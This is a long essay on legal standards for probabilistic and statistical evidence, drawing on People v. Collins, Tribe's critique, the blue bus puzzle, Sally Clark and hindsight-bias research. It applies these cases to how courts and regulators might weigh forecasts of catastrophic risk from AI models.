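The best argument for strictness is that people have often presented guesses in court as science. In *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California robbery case, a prosecutor multiplied probabilities that he had made up. In 2015 the FBI reported that its examiners had made false or overstated claims about hair comparisons in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. One recurring error was giving a probability for a match when nobody had the data to calculate one. Judges had admitted this testimony for decades, even though defence lawyers were free to cross-examine, which is strong evidence that cross-examination alone does not reliably expose a bad number.

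One argument for admitting an estimate is that a claimant who warns of a new danger bears the burden of proof but has no record of past cases to draw on. If the judge excludes the only estimate, the claimant loses without anyone having decided that the danger is small. The developer also holds most of the data. Requiring "sufficient facts" from outsiders could reward a company for running few tests or for keeping the results to itself, unless the court orders it to disclose them.

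Later evidence has given some support both to judges who excluded expert testimony and to experts whose testimony was excluded. In 2013 American regulators again approved the combination of ingredients in Bendectin for sale, which suggests that the judges in *Daubert* were right to exclude the parents' experts. In the same year the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PCBs as a cause of cancer in humans. The agency relied mainly on evidence about skin cancer, so its finding did not prove that the electrician in *Joiner* was right about the cause of his lung cancer, but it made his experts' general suspicion of the chemicals more plausible than it had seemed.

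Much of the conflict goes away if judges exclude unsupported numbers and admit the observations behind them. The engineers who warned against the Challenger launch, for example, had evidence that rubber seals in the boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, and that cold made the seals less flexible. A court applying Rule 702 strictly could have admitted that evidence.

This approach stops working when the law sets a numerical threshold. If an official may halt a model only when the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, testimony that the safeguards share a weakness does not show that the risk is above that threshold. Somebody has to supply a figure, and unless the judge accepts a less certain method than a laboratory would, the threshold cannot be enforced. A range with disclosed inputs is probably the most a court can reasonably demand.

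## Why courts distrust bare statistics, and whether that applies to forecasts of risk

A judge may admit a probability estimate as evidence and still refuse to decide the case on it. Courts have often declined to hold anyone liable on bare statistical evidence, meaning figures about a group with nothing specific to the case. If that reluctance extends to forecasts, a regulator who halts a model because of the 1 in 50 estimate could lose in court even if every input to the estimate is sound.

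### People v. Collins

On 18 June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who roughly fitted the description. At trial Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbour admitted that he had been unsure about Malcolm at a police line-up.

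To strengthen this weak case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor and asked him to assume these probabilities: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde, 1 in 10 for a bearded Black man and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor told the jury that his figures were conservative and the real chance was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants.

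Malcolm appealed, and California's supreme court reversed his conviction. Sullivan (1968) gave the majority's reasons in *People v. Collins*. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six probabilities, and his own witness had said he could not put a figure on yellow cars. Multiplying the probabilities was valid only if the six features were independent, but most men with beards also have moustaches. The calculation did not account for the possibility that the witnesses were mistaken or that the driver wore a false beard.

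The prosecutor's most fundamental error was to treat the chance that a random couple would fit the description as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, a confusion known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In an appendix to its opinion, the court accepted his figure of 1 in 12 million and supposed that about 12 million couples could have been in the area. On those assumptions, given that one couple fitted the description, the chance that at least one other did is over 40%. By a similar calculation, if the police picked a couple only because they fitted the description, the chance that the couple were the robbers would be about 63%.

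In *People v. Collins*, Justice Sullivan disclaimed any "general disapproval" of mathematics in court and objected mostly to bad mathematics. His objections that the probabilities lacked evidence and that the factors were wrongly assumed to be independent apply equally to a safety case that multiplies probabilities. The prosecutor's fallacy is less of a danger before any harm has occurred, because nobody is trying to identify a culprit.

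### Finkelstein and Fairley against Tribe

In 1970 Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, proposed a way to use such figures correctly. They imagined a woman stabbed to death after a violent quarrel with her boyfriend. A palm print on the knife matches his, and one person in a thousand has a print like it. Each juror would first estimate the probability that he was the killer from the other evidence. An expert would then show the jurors how the print should change that estimate, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. If p is the juror's first estimate and f is how common the print is, the new probability is:

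p / (p + f × (1 − p))

A juror who began at 25% would end at 99.7%, and one who began at 1% would end at about 91%.

*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe 1971) attacked the proposal. Laurence Tribe was a young Harvard law professor with a mathematics degree. As a court clerk, he had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion, a role he did not disclose until 2004. He doubted that jurors could turn a vague suspicion into a meaningful first estimate. A juror might write down 33% rather than 43% purely by chance, and the formula would then give a result that looked precise but depended on that arbitrary choice.

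Tribe's most telling objection was that people neglect what they can't count in favor of what they can. Finkelstein and Fairley had assumed that the killer would certainly leave a matching print and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. But a killer might wear gloves, or might frame the boyfriend by using a knife he had handled. If there is a 10% chance that a guilty man would leave no matching print, and a 10% chance that someone framed an innocent one, the 99.7% probability of guilt falls to 75%. Tribe needed the formula to show this, and he conceded that mathematics is useful for exposing such mistakes, but he objected to giving jurors the formula at trial.

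Tribe also warned that pieces of evidence can interact. Suppose a robbery took fifteen minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 a.m. A sighting of the suspect half a mile away at 3:10 would make him look guiltier, and so would a sighting there at 3:20. Together the two sightings clear him, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have committed the robbery. A juror who weighed each sighting separately would wrongly count both as evidence of guilt. Tribe had another concern about numbers, which was that in a stabbing case, a probability that the defendant held the knife could distract the jury from whether he meant to kill.

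Tribe's other objections would apply even if the calculations were correct. Asking jurors for a starting probability of guilt is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. A jury that convicts at a 95% probability of guilt openly accepts a 1 in 20 chance of punishing an innocent person, whereas a jury told to be as sure as possible does not aim at any error rate. A trial is also partly a public ritual for settling conflict, and people may not accept verdicts based on calculations they cannot follow.

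These last objections matter much less when a company wants to sell a product than when a person faces prison. The objection about gloves and frame-ups matters more, because a safety case can just as easily leave out the chance that its whole argument is wrong.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Tribe and the court in *Collins* worried about misleading numbers, but correct numbers pose a harder puzzle. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, 499 of whom had paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed the fence. It is therefore more likely than not (50.1%) that any given spectator got in without paying. If that were enough to win a lawsuit, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

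People remain uncomfortable with bare statistics even when the probability is higher. The law professor Charles Nesson described a prison yard where 99 out of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard, and no evidence shows which one stood aside. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one chosen at random.

In the best-known version of the puzzle, a bus runs someone down, and the only evidence about who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. The puzzle comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the claimant could show only that the defendant ran the one bus line licensed to use the street. The Massachusetts court accepted that the "mathematical chances" might favour her somewhat, but ruled that this was not enough.

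In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share the courts' distrust of bare statistics. His mock jurors read about a colour-blind woman whose dog was killed by a bus that was either blue or grey. Some learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the traffic on that road. Others learned that a weigh-station attendant ten minutes' drive away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log was right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80%, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

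Wells thought that people want evidence they would have to disbelieve if they reached the opposite verdict. If the bus was grey, the attendant's log would be wrong, but the traffic figures would still be correct. Later experiments counted against this explanation. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) found more support for the idea that people hesitate when they can easily imagine that a grey bus was responsible. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reports that this explained only part of the effect. It also reports that mock jurors trusted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so the preference is not simply for people over numbers.

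Some of the effect looks like a moral judgement. In experiments that Hal Arkes and colleagues published in 2012, people who thought it unfair to blame a company merely because it was probably responsible were much more likely to rule in its favour. But adding a witness who proved unreliable under cross-examination also changed verdicts without changing people's probability estimates, which is hard to defend on any theory of fairness. Participants in such studies read short summaries and had nothing at stake, so the figures are a poor guide to how often real juries would do the same.

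### What a bare statistic lacks

Philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with the 80% figure in a way that would justify the courts' distrust of it. Any explanation has to deal with DNA evidence, where the puzzle raises practical questions, as Ross notes in *Recent work on the proof paradox*. Police sometimes find a suspect only by searching a DNA database, and nothing else connects him to the crime. The evidence against him is then a match and a statistic about how rare his profile is.

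Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that good evidence has a causal link to the disputed fact. If a witness saw a blue bus hit the victim, the accident caused her testimony, but it did not cause Blue's 80% share of the town's buses. A DNA match passes this test because the culprit left the trace. But the testimony of a drunk witness on a dark night also has a causal link to the accident, so a causal link is not enough to make evidence good. Thomson's test also doesn't explain how people react to evidence. In another of Wells's scenarios, the tyre tracks at the scene matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. The bus that killed the dog made those tracks, yet mock jurors treated them much like evidence about market share. *Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) combines Thomson's idea with numerical thresholds. On that view, a high enough probability proves a case, but working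 out the probability takes a causal analysis as well as statistics.

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher focused on whether evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Blue's share of the buses would be 80% whichever company's bus had hit the victim, whereas a witness who saw a grey bus would probably have said so. They thought courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on behaviour, not for its own sake. If the organiser of the rodeo can win a lawsuit against everyone in the stands, paying does not protect a spectator from losing one, so he has less reason to pay.

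This account explains the gatecrasher case well. It also treats DNA evidence sensibly, because a laboratory would almost certainly have reported no match if the suspect had not left the trace. It is less convincing where the verdict has little effect on anyone's behaviour. It also does not easily explain why a court should prefer a witness who is right 60% of the time to a statistic that is right 99% of the time, unless better incentives outweigh many wrong verdicts.

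Martin Smith thinks the important question is whether an error would need explaining. If a sober witness says a bus was blue and it was actually grey, there must be an explanation, such as bad light, a lie or a lapse of memory. But if we conclude that the bus was blue only because 80% of buses are, the error needs no explanation. Smith calls the witness's support "normic" because it depends on what would normally be true. A chance DNA match would also need no explanation, so Smith puts a match from a database search in the same group as the bus statistic. Some American appeal courts disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) quotes a Missouri judge who thought such a match could support a conviction by itself when the chance of a coincidence was one in a quintillion. Smith's view seems hard to accept if it means freeing a suspect against those odds because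 a coincidence would need no explanation.

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes distinguished how much evidence there is from which way it points. He called the amount of evidence its "weight", though "completeness" is clearer here because "weight" has a different legal meaning. A probability of 80% could come from one fact or from a thorough investigation. Cohen developed the idea for law, and Dale Nance has argued that a court should not find against anyone until it has the evidence that a conscientious investigation would produce. In the bus case, one would expect that evidence to include timetables, drivers' records and an inspection of the buses for damage. Tribe had made a similar point. If a claimant offers only market share and cannot explain why, a court may reasonably suspect that the missing evidence would have hurt the claim, and put the true probability below 50% even if Blue runs 99%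 of the buses.

Completeness explains the bus case better than the other theories do, and gives a court something practical to ask for. It doesn't help with the gatecrasher or the prisoners, where, by assumption, nobody could find more evidence.

### The case for deciding by the number

Legal probabilists think that a high enough probability should be enough for a verdict and that the courts' reluctance is partly a prejudice. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in a Florida law review, argues that statistics alone can justify a verdict. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan offered a more qualified defence in 2019. This line of reply, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that the puzzles are invented stories far from real trials, and that people's reactions to them may be a poor guide to what courts should do. Courts readily accept eyewitnesses, even though they are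 often wrong and easy to influence.

The argument for relying on the statistic is strongest when one counts mistakes. In 1,000 accidents like the one in the bus case, a court that always found against Blue would be wrong 200 times. A court that never did would wrongly deny 800 victims compensation. A court would be more comfortable with mistakes based on witness testimony, but if it relied on witnesses who were right 70% of the time, it would make 300 mistakes, 100 more than with the statistic.

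Critics also complain that a numerical standard lets trivial differences decide cases. If two more spectators had paid at the rodeo, the organiser would lose every case instead of winning them all. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* answers that any standard, including "reasonable doubt", has a sharp cut-off somewhere, and that expressing the standard as a probability only makes the cut-off visible.

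Counting wrong verdicts doesn't show who bears them. If courts always found against Blue, it would pay for all 1,000 accidents though it caused only 800, while the grey company would pay for none, however carelessly it drove. So even someone who cares only about reducing accidents has a reason to want more evidence than the 80% figure. No single theory fits every case, but two practical concerns cover most of them. A court should worry about a bare statistic when somebody could have produced better evidence, and when accepting it would give people nothing to gain by behaving well.

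### When the risk is the fact in issue

In the bus case, the disputed fact is which company's bus hit the victim, and one company's 80% share of the town's buses is evidence about that. If a competition law forbade any company to run more than 75% of the buses, the same 80% share would itself prove the violation, and nobody would object that the proof was merely statistical.

A rule that lets an official halt any model whose yearly risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 is more like the competition law. Since the official has to prove only the risk, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that a catastrophe probably won't happen. Tribe's critique allows for such a rule, because he excluded disputes in which the law itself makes a mathematical question decisive, such as a company's market share, a victim's expected lifetime earnings or the "likely effects of some process".

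A court can ask about a past risk, such as whether last year's deployment was too risky, or about a particular future event, such as whether a flood will reach a particular house. The distinction between risks and particular events is therefore different from the distinction between past and future. In 1915 New York's highest court relied on the latter, holding that probabilities could help with future events, such as how long someone would live, but not with whether a past event had happened. Tribe was right to reject that line, because people turn to probabilities when they lack better evidence, whether about the past or the future.

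For forecasts of risk, the paradox no longer includes a gap between a high probability and the event. The estimate can still differ from the risk itself, and the theories about bare statistics remain useful there. A catastrophe that has not happened cannot cause any evidence, but weak safeguards can cause a model to fail tests. Sensitivity is especially useful because it leads an adjudicator to ask whether this expert would have given a different figure if the model had been safer. An expert who would say 1 in 50 about every powerful model, whatever the tests showed, has offered no evidence about this one, and neither has a developer who would have found a way to report 1 in 10,000 regardless.

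The choice of comparison group causes more trouble. Charles Shonubi was caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. A government expert used seizures from 117 other Nigerian couriers at the same airport to calculate a 99% chance that he had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on those trips. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. The statistics don't show why other couriers are the right comparison and other toll collectors an absurd one. Deciding that requires knowing what makes couriers carry more or less. Another expert objected that the data did not show how experienced the 117 couriers were, so nobody could check whether beginners carried smaller loads. A federal appeals court eventually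 rejected the estimate and required evidence specific to Shonubi.

The blue bus problem can also arise with AI models. Suppose a regulator knows only that four-fifths of models with a certain level of coding skill carry a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000. Halting a particular model on that basis would rely on the kind of inference that courts refused to draw against the bus company. The developer would get no credit for its safeguards, even if it had spent heavily on them. A legislature may choose to restrict a whole class of models, as it sets one speed limit for good and bad drivers. But if a rule depends on the individual model's risk, the regulator needs evidence about that model.

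The adjudicator should also ask what evidence is missing and who could have supplied it. If a developer refused to let outside attackers test its safeguards, it should not be able to argue that its opponent's figure is poorly supported. Nor should a regulator be able to rely on a rough guess if it had the power to order those tests and months to do so.

### The best case against the distinction

A sceptic could call this argument a trick of wording, because the 1 in 50 is a degree of belief, not a property of the model that someone could measure like the number of buses in a town. Either the model will contribute to a catastrophe this year or it won't. On this view, "the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000" only describes the state of the evidence, and an official who acts on it imposes a real loss to prevent something that will probably never happen. Even if 1 in 50 is exactly right, 49 out of 50 such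 orders will stop a model that would have got through the year without a catastrophe, whereas the rodeo organiser would be wrong about only about half the spectators.

The sceptic can also point out that a state that wanted to lock people up using statistics about their neighbourhood or age could rewrite its law to make dangerousness, rather than a past crime, the ground for detention. The probability would then be the fact in issue, but most people would find the new law at least as unjust as convicting a random prisoner from Nesson's yard.

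The example shows that a legislature cannot make a bare statistic fair just by changing the question, but it does not show that acting on risk is always unfair. Police stop a driver who is doing 120 miles an hour through a town, although most such trips end without a death, because exposing others to that danger is itself a wrong. Halting a product is also a much smaller imposition than imprisoning a person. And a developer can fix its safeguards and ask for a new assessment, whereas a spectator who has paid for his seat can do nothing more to lower the 50.1%. This last difference holds only if the estimate would fall when the safeguards improved, which is another reason to insist on sensitivity.

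The sceptic is right that nobody can observe the risk directly. A law can deal with this by defining the risk as the one a competent assessor would find on the evidence reasonably available. The official then has to prove a claim about the evidence rather than a fact about the world. Courts decide similar questions whenever they ask whether someone took reasonable care. The distinction is therefore sound for orders that prevent a risk, provided that the estimate concerns the particular model and takes account of the evidence that people could reasonably have gathered. It does not support using a forecast to punish a developer for a catastrophe or to make the developer pay for one.

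### Proving causation after a catastrophe

Once people have died, the legal question is again about an event, namely whether the model contributed to those deaths. Courts have long faced this problem in disease cases, where a victim can often show that a chemical causes cancer in general but not that it caused their own cancer.

One common answer is the "doubling of risk" test. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people get a certain disease anyway, and that among workers exposed to a chemical the figure is 25. The chemical accounts for 15 of the 25 cases, so the chance that it caused any one worker's disease is 60%, which is more likely than not. If the figure among exposed workers were 18, the chemical would account for 8 of the 18, or 44%. In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by R, the probability that it caused a given case is:

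(R − 1) / R

This exceeds one half only when R is more than 2. The court that finally excluded the parents' experts in *Daubert* relied on this reasoning, noting that none of the experts claimed Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

Because the test is all or nothing, all 25 workers in the first group would win, including the 10 who would have fallen ill anyway, and all 18 in the second group would lose, including the 8 whom the chemical harmed. The formula can also understate the probability. If the chemical brings forward a disease that some workers would have developed later, it has harmed more people than there are extra cases.

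Applied to the invented example, the test would let the forecast decide the case. Suppose a mass poisoning of this kind had a yearly chance of 1 in 100 without the model. If the model added 1 in 50, as the opposing expert thinks, the total would be 3 in 100 and the chance that the model was responsible would be two-thirds. If it added 1 in 10,000, that chance would be about 1%. The bereaved families would win only if the court accepted the higher forecast, even though neither forecast contains any information about this poisoning. A record of the poisoner's conversations with the model would be far better evidence, and if the developer has one, a court should give very little weight to forecasts made before release.

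Sometimes no such record exists. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage and that later caused cancer in some of the users' daughters. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and decades later the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. California's supreme court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its own share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award.

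Dividing damages by market share avoids the unfairness in the bus case. Blue would pay 80% of the cost of each unexplained accident instead of all of it, and the grey company would pay its share too. Over many accidents, each would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. But the method depends on the products being interchangeable, and American courts have mostly refused to extend it to products that vary in how dangerous they are. Two AI models with equal numbers of users can differ greatly in how much they would help a poisoner, so the developer with the better safeguards would pay for more harm than its model had caused.

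The British courts went further for one disease. *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) concerned Enid Costello, who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. She had breathed small amounts of asbestos at the factory where she worked and, like everyone else in her town, outdoors. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk by 18%, from about 24 in a million to about 28. By the formula above, the chance that the factory's asbestos caused her death was only about 15%, and the judge dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a ruling in favour of Costello's daughter under a special rule for mesothelioma. Because science cannot show which fibres caused the disease, the rule makes an employer liable if it materially increased the risk. The employer had to pay in full. Several of the judges also doubted that a statistic showing a doubled risk could by itself prove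 what had caused an individual's illness.

English courts have kept this exception largely to diseases caused by asbestos, and an AI catastrophe would fit it awkwardly because a company can usually trace a conversation, whereas science cannot trace an asbestos fibre to its source. When a company can't trace a conversation, it is often because it chose to delete its records or to release the model for anyone to run on a private computer. A court that followed Tribe's reasoning about missing evidence would hold deleted records against a company that should have kept them. Open release is a harder case because there were never any records to keep, and the families might have only the kind of statistic that failed in *Smith v. Rapid Transit*.

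## How judges, jurors and officials misread risk figures

A court can admit a sound estimate of the right risk and still decide badly because the people who use it misunderstand it. Psychologists have studied such misunderstandings for about fifty years, using forensic evidence, medical tests, weather forecasts and car accidents. They do not appear to have run these experiments with AI safety cases, so any conclusion about how people would read the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 is an inference from other fields.

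### Sally Clark and the 1 in 73 million

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. The boys had died thirteen months apart, each less than three months old, and she said both deaths were natural. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got that figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated rate of cot death among babies in affluent families where nobody smokes.

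Meadow made the same mistake as the prosecutor in *Collins* by treating the deaths as independent. Brothers share genes and a home, and a family that has lost one baby to cot death is more likely than other families to lose another. The correct figure would still have been very small, and a jury could easily have mistaken it for the chance that Clark was innocent, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Mothers also very rarely murder two of their babies, and the jury needed to know which of the two explanations was more common. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by about nine to one. On that estimate, someone who knew only that both babies had died suddenly should have put the chance of murder at about 10%.

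The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a prosecution pathologist had failed to disclose test results suggesting that one boy had died of an infection. The judges added that the statistic alone would probably have been enough to quash them. Concern about such cases led statisticians to start working with lawyers, and that work produced the Royal Statistical Society's guide for barristers, *Statistics and probability for advocates*.

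A developer can commit the same fallacy with test results, by reasoning that if a dangerous model has only a 5% chance of passing a set of tests, a model that passes is 95% likely to be safe. Suppose that safe models always pass and that nine out of ten models of this kind are dangerous. Of 1,000 such models, 900 are dangerous and 45 of those pass, along with all 100 safe ones. So 45 of the 145 models that pass, or about 31%, are dangerous.

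### Too much weight or too little

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named the prosecutor's fallacy after an experienced prosecutor insisted to one of them that it was correct reasoning. They gave 144 undergraduates a case in which a masked man had robbed a liquor store. The police had caught a suspect nearby, and his hair matched a hair found inside the mask. Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent. The others read that 2% of people had matching hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. In the first group, 22% put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, which is 100% minus 2%. In the second group, only 4% did. The average estimate was 72% in the first group and 53% in the second, although both had the same information.

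The opposite error, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss a match because many other people would match too. This overlooks that almost none of those 20,000 people were near the shop. In a second experiment, 73 students read an argument based on each fallacy in a murder case where the suspect and the killer shared a blood type found in 1% of people. The defence argument convinced 69% of them, the prosecution argument convinced 29%, and only 22% saw that both were wrong. A detective who had thought the suspect 10% likely to be guilty should have raised that to 92% after the match, but the students' average answer was 28%.

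These students undervalued the evidence far more than they overvalued it. *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence* reports two jury simulations, one with 223 mock jurors, in which people often misunderstood the statistics but showed no sign of the prosecutor's fallacy. These findings only partly support the old fear that numbers overwhelm juries. In a dispute over an AI model, a hearing officer might just as easily dismiss a failed safety test because many harmless models fail it too.

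Judges do somewhat better, but not well. *Inside the Judicial Mind* describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges. In one problem, a barrel broke loose at a warehouse and injured a passer-by, and the judges had to estimate the chance that carelessness was the cause. Workers secured barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance. Of 10,000 barrels, workers would secure 10 carelessly, and 9 of those would break loose, along with about 100 of the properly secured ones. The chance that carelessness caused the accident is therefore 9 in about 109, or about 8%. Roughly 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and another 40% chose 76 to 100%.

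### One risk in different words

Jonathan Koehler, then at the University of Texas, gave mock jurors the same DNA evidence in two mathematically equivalent forms. One group heard percentages such as 0.1%, worded to stress how unlikely the defendant was to match by coincidence. The other heard frequencies such as 1 in 1,000, worded to stress how many other people would match (Newswise, *Conviction or Acquittal*). Times Higher Education reports that 56% of the first group thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of the second.

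Koehler had changed both the format of the number and whom the jurors were thinking about. In later work, he and Laura Macchi argued that people find a match less convincing when they can easily imagine somebody else who would match. "1 in 1,000" helps them imagine such a person, but "0.1 in 100" does not, because nobody can picture a tenth of a person. *‘The Innocent v The Fickle Few’* contrasts this theory with the view that frequencies simply make statistics easier to judge accurately. If Koehler and Macchi are right, "one deployment in 10,000 ends in mass death" will sound worse than "0.01%", because it gives the listener a disaster to imagine. The developer would therefore prefer to state the risk as a percentage, while its opponent would prefer a frequency.

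Prosecutors in an Australian case presented a DNA statistic to the jury in two ways, saying that 1 in 1,600 people would share the profile and that the evidence excluded 99.9% of people. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Statistical theatre*, the High Court dismissed the appeal and declined to ban exclusion percentages.

Replacing numbers with words misleads readers in a different way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means one below 1%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues had 223 people read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities they conveyed. The answers were much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among people who had the scale in front of them. A later study of more than 10,000 people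 in 24 countries found the same pattern. In both studies, printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought people's answers closer to the intended meaning.

On the panel's scale, the developer's 1 in 10,000 and the opposing expert's 1 in 50 are both "very unlikely", so the phrase hides their disagreement. An adjudicator who reads in Anthropic's risk report that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" should ask what range of probabilities the company means.

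Describing the strength of evidence in words can even move people's beliefs in the wrong direction. Kristy Martire, a forensic psychologist, warns in NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* that putting forensic conclusions into words creates its own problems. In 2013 Martire and colleagues found that many mock jurors became less inclined to think the defendant guilty when an expert said the evidence gave weak support to the prosecution. An official could similarly take "weak evidence that the safeguards fail" as evidence that they work.

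### Four misreadings of the developer's figures

In a survey published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on about 30% of the days with such a forecast. A majority of New Yorkers chose that answer. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area. The forecast leaves out what the 30% is a share of, and people make their own assumptions.

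Safety cases leave similar gaps. The most alarming mistake would be to read the developer's 95% confidence as a 5% chance of catastrophe. The 5% is the chance that the argument fails. The yearly risk of catastrophe was 1 in 100 if the argument failed, and about 6 in 10,000 overall, roughly an eightieth of 5%. The misreading would raise the expected loss from $6 million to $500 million.

An official may also mistake an upper bound for a best estimate. Suppose the developer's figure of 1 in 100 for its safeguards' failure rate is the upper bound from 299 trials without a failure. A simple rule, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before the tests, gives a best estimate of 1 in 301. The yearly risk would then be about 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. But it would be equally wrong to treat the 1 in 10,000 as a worst case, because the number of attempts and their lethality are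 only best guesses. If both are three times as high as guessed, the risk could be 9 in 10,000.

Dropping a condition can distort the risk in either direction. The developer estimates that 1 in 1,000 of the attempts *that get past the safeguards* will kill 50 or more people. Without that condition, ten attempts a year seem to carry a risk of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000. That figure, in turn, assumes that the developer's argument is sound, and leaving out this assumption makes the risk look about six times too low.

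The last mistake is to confuse risk per use, per year and over the model's lifetime. Suppose people use the model a billion times a year for ten years. The developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year is then 1 in 10 trillion per use and about 1 in 1,000 over the model's lifetime. The expert's estimate of 1 in 50 per year is 1 in 50 billion per use, which sounds negligible, and about 18% over the lifetime. Someone who compared the developer's lifetime figure with a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 would think the model had reached the limit, when its estimated yearly risk was a tenth of that.

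People's choices depend on the period over which a risk is stated. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people the chance of dying on a single car trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, and others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. Of the lifetime group, 39% said they would use seat belts more, compared with 10% of the single-trip group. The sensible period for an adjudicator is the one the decision covers. For a 90-day halt, the developer's figure becomes about 1 in 40,000 and the expert's about 1 in 200.

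### Judging a risk after the harm

A court judging the developer's care after a catastrophe may use the Hand formula from American law to decide whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability beforehand. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was always likely, makes that probability hard to judge fairly.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect of hindsight on 76 Stanford students in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. The students heard evidence about whether a city should pay $100,000 a year for someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case ice or debris caused a flood that did $1 million of damage. The expense was justified only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Among students told that the city had yet to decide, 24% favoured paying. Among those told that the city had declined and a flood had followed, 58% held it liable,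 although the evidence was almost identical and they were told to consider only what people knew at the time. A third group heard the same case as the second but was also warned about hindsight and told to imagine other outcomes, and 56% of them held the city liable.

*What Juries Can't Do Well*, by Hastie and Viscusi, compared 277 mock jurors with 95 state judges in a case about a railway with dangerous track. Before any accident, 33% of the jurors would have kept an order that stopped the trains. After an accident that damaged a river, 67% wanted to punish the company. The judges' figures were 15% and 25%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of that size. But the judges' estimates of the accident's probability nearly doubled with hindsight, as the jurors' did.

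Exxon paid for part of that research, and Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes its case against juries. One weakness is that one group decided whether to keep a safety order, while the other decided whether to punish a company. Later work supports the finding that judges' estimates shift more than their rulings. In 2011 Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich reported that judges who knew a police search had found evidence rated that outcome as more likely, yet ruled much as other judges did on whether the police had good grounds to search. But in 2016 Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found hindsight bias in German judges' assessments of negligence, which are closer to what a lawsuit over an AI catastrophe would require.

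A catastrophe is also evidence about the earlier risk, and *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for having no consistent way to use such evidence. Suppose that before the catastrophe an adjudicator gave the opposing expert a 1% chance of being right and the developer 99%. If a catastrophe in the first year is 200 times as likely on the expert's figure as on the developer's, the expert's chance of being right should rise to 67% once one happens. That is a good reason to think the model was dangerous, but it counts against the developer only if a careful company would have discovered the danger beforehand.

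### Companies that write the number down

A company that calculates a risk and goes ahead may face a harsher jury than one that never calculated it. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes two experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. In the first, 489 people read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system but did not. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided.

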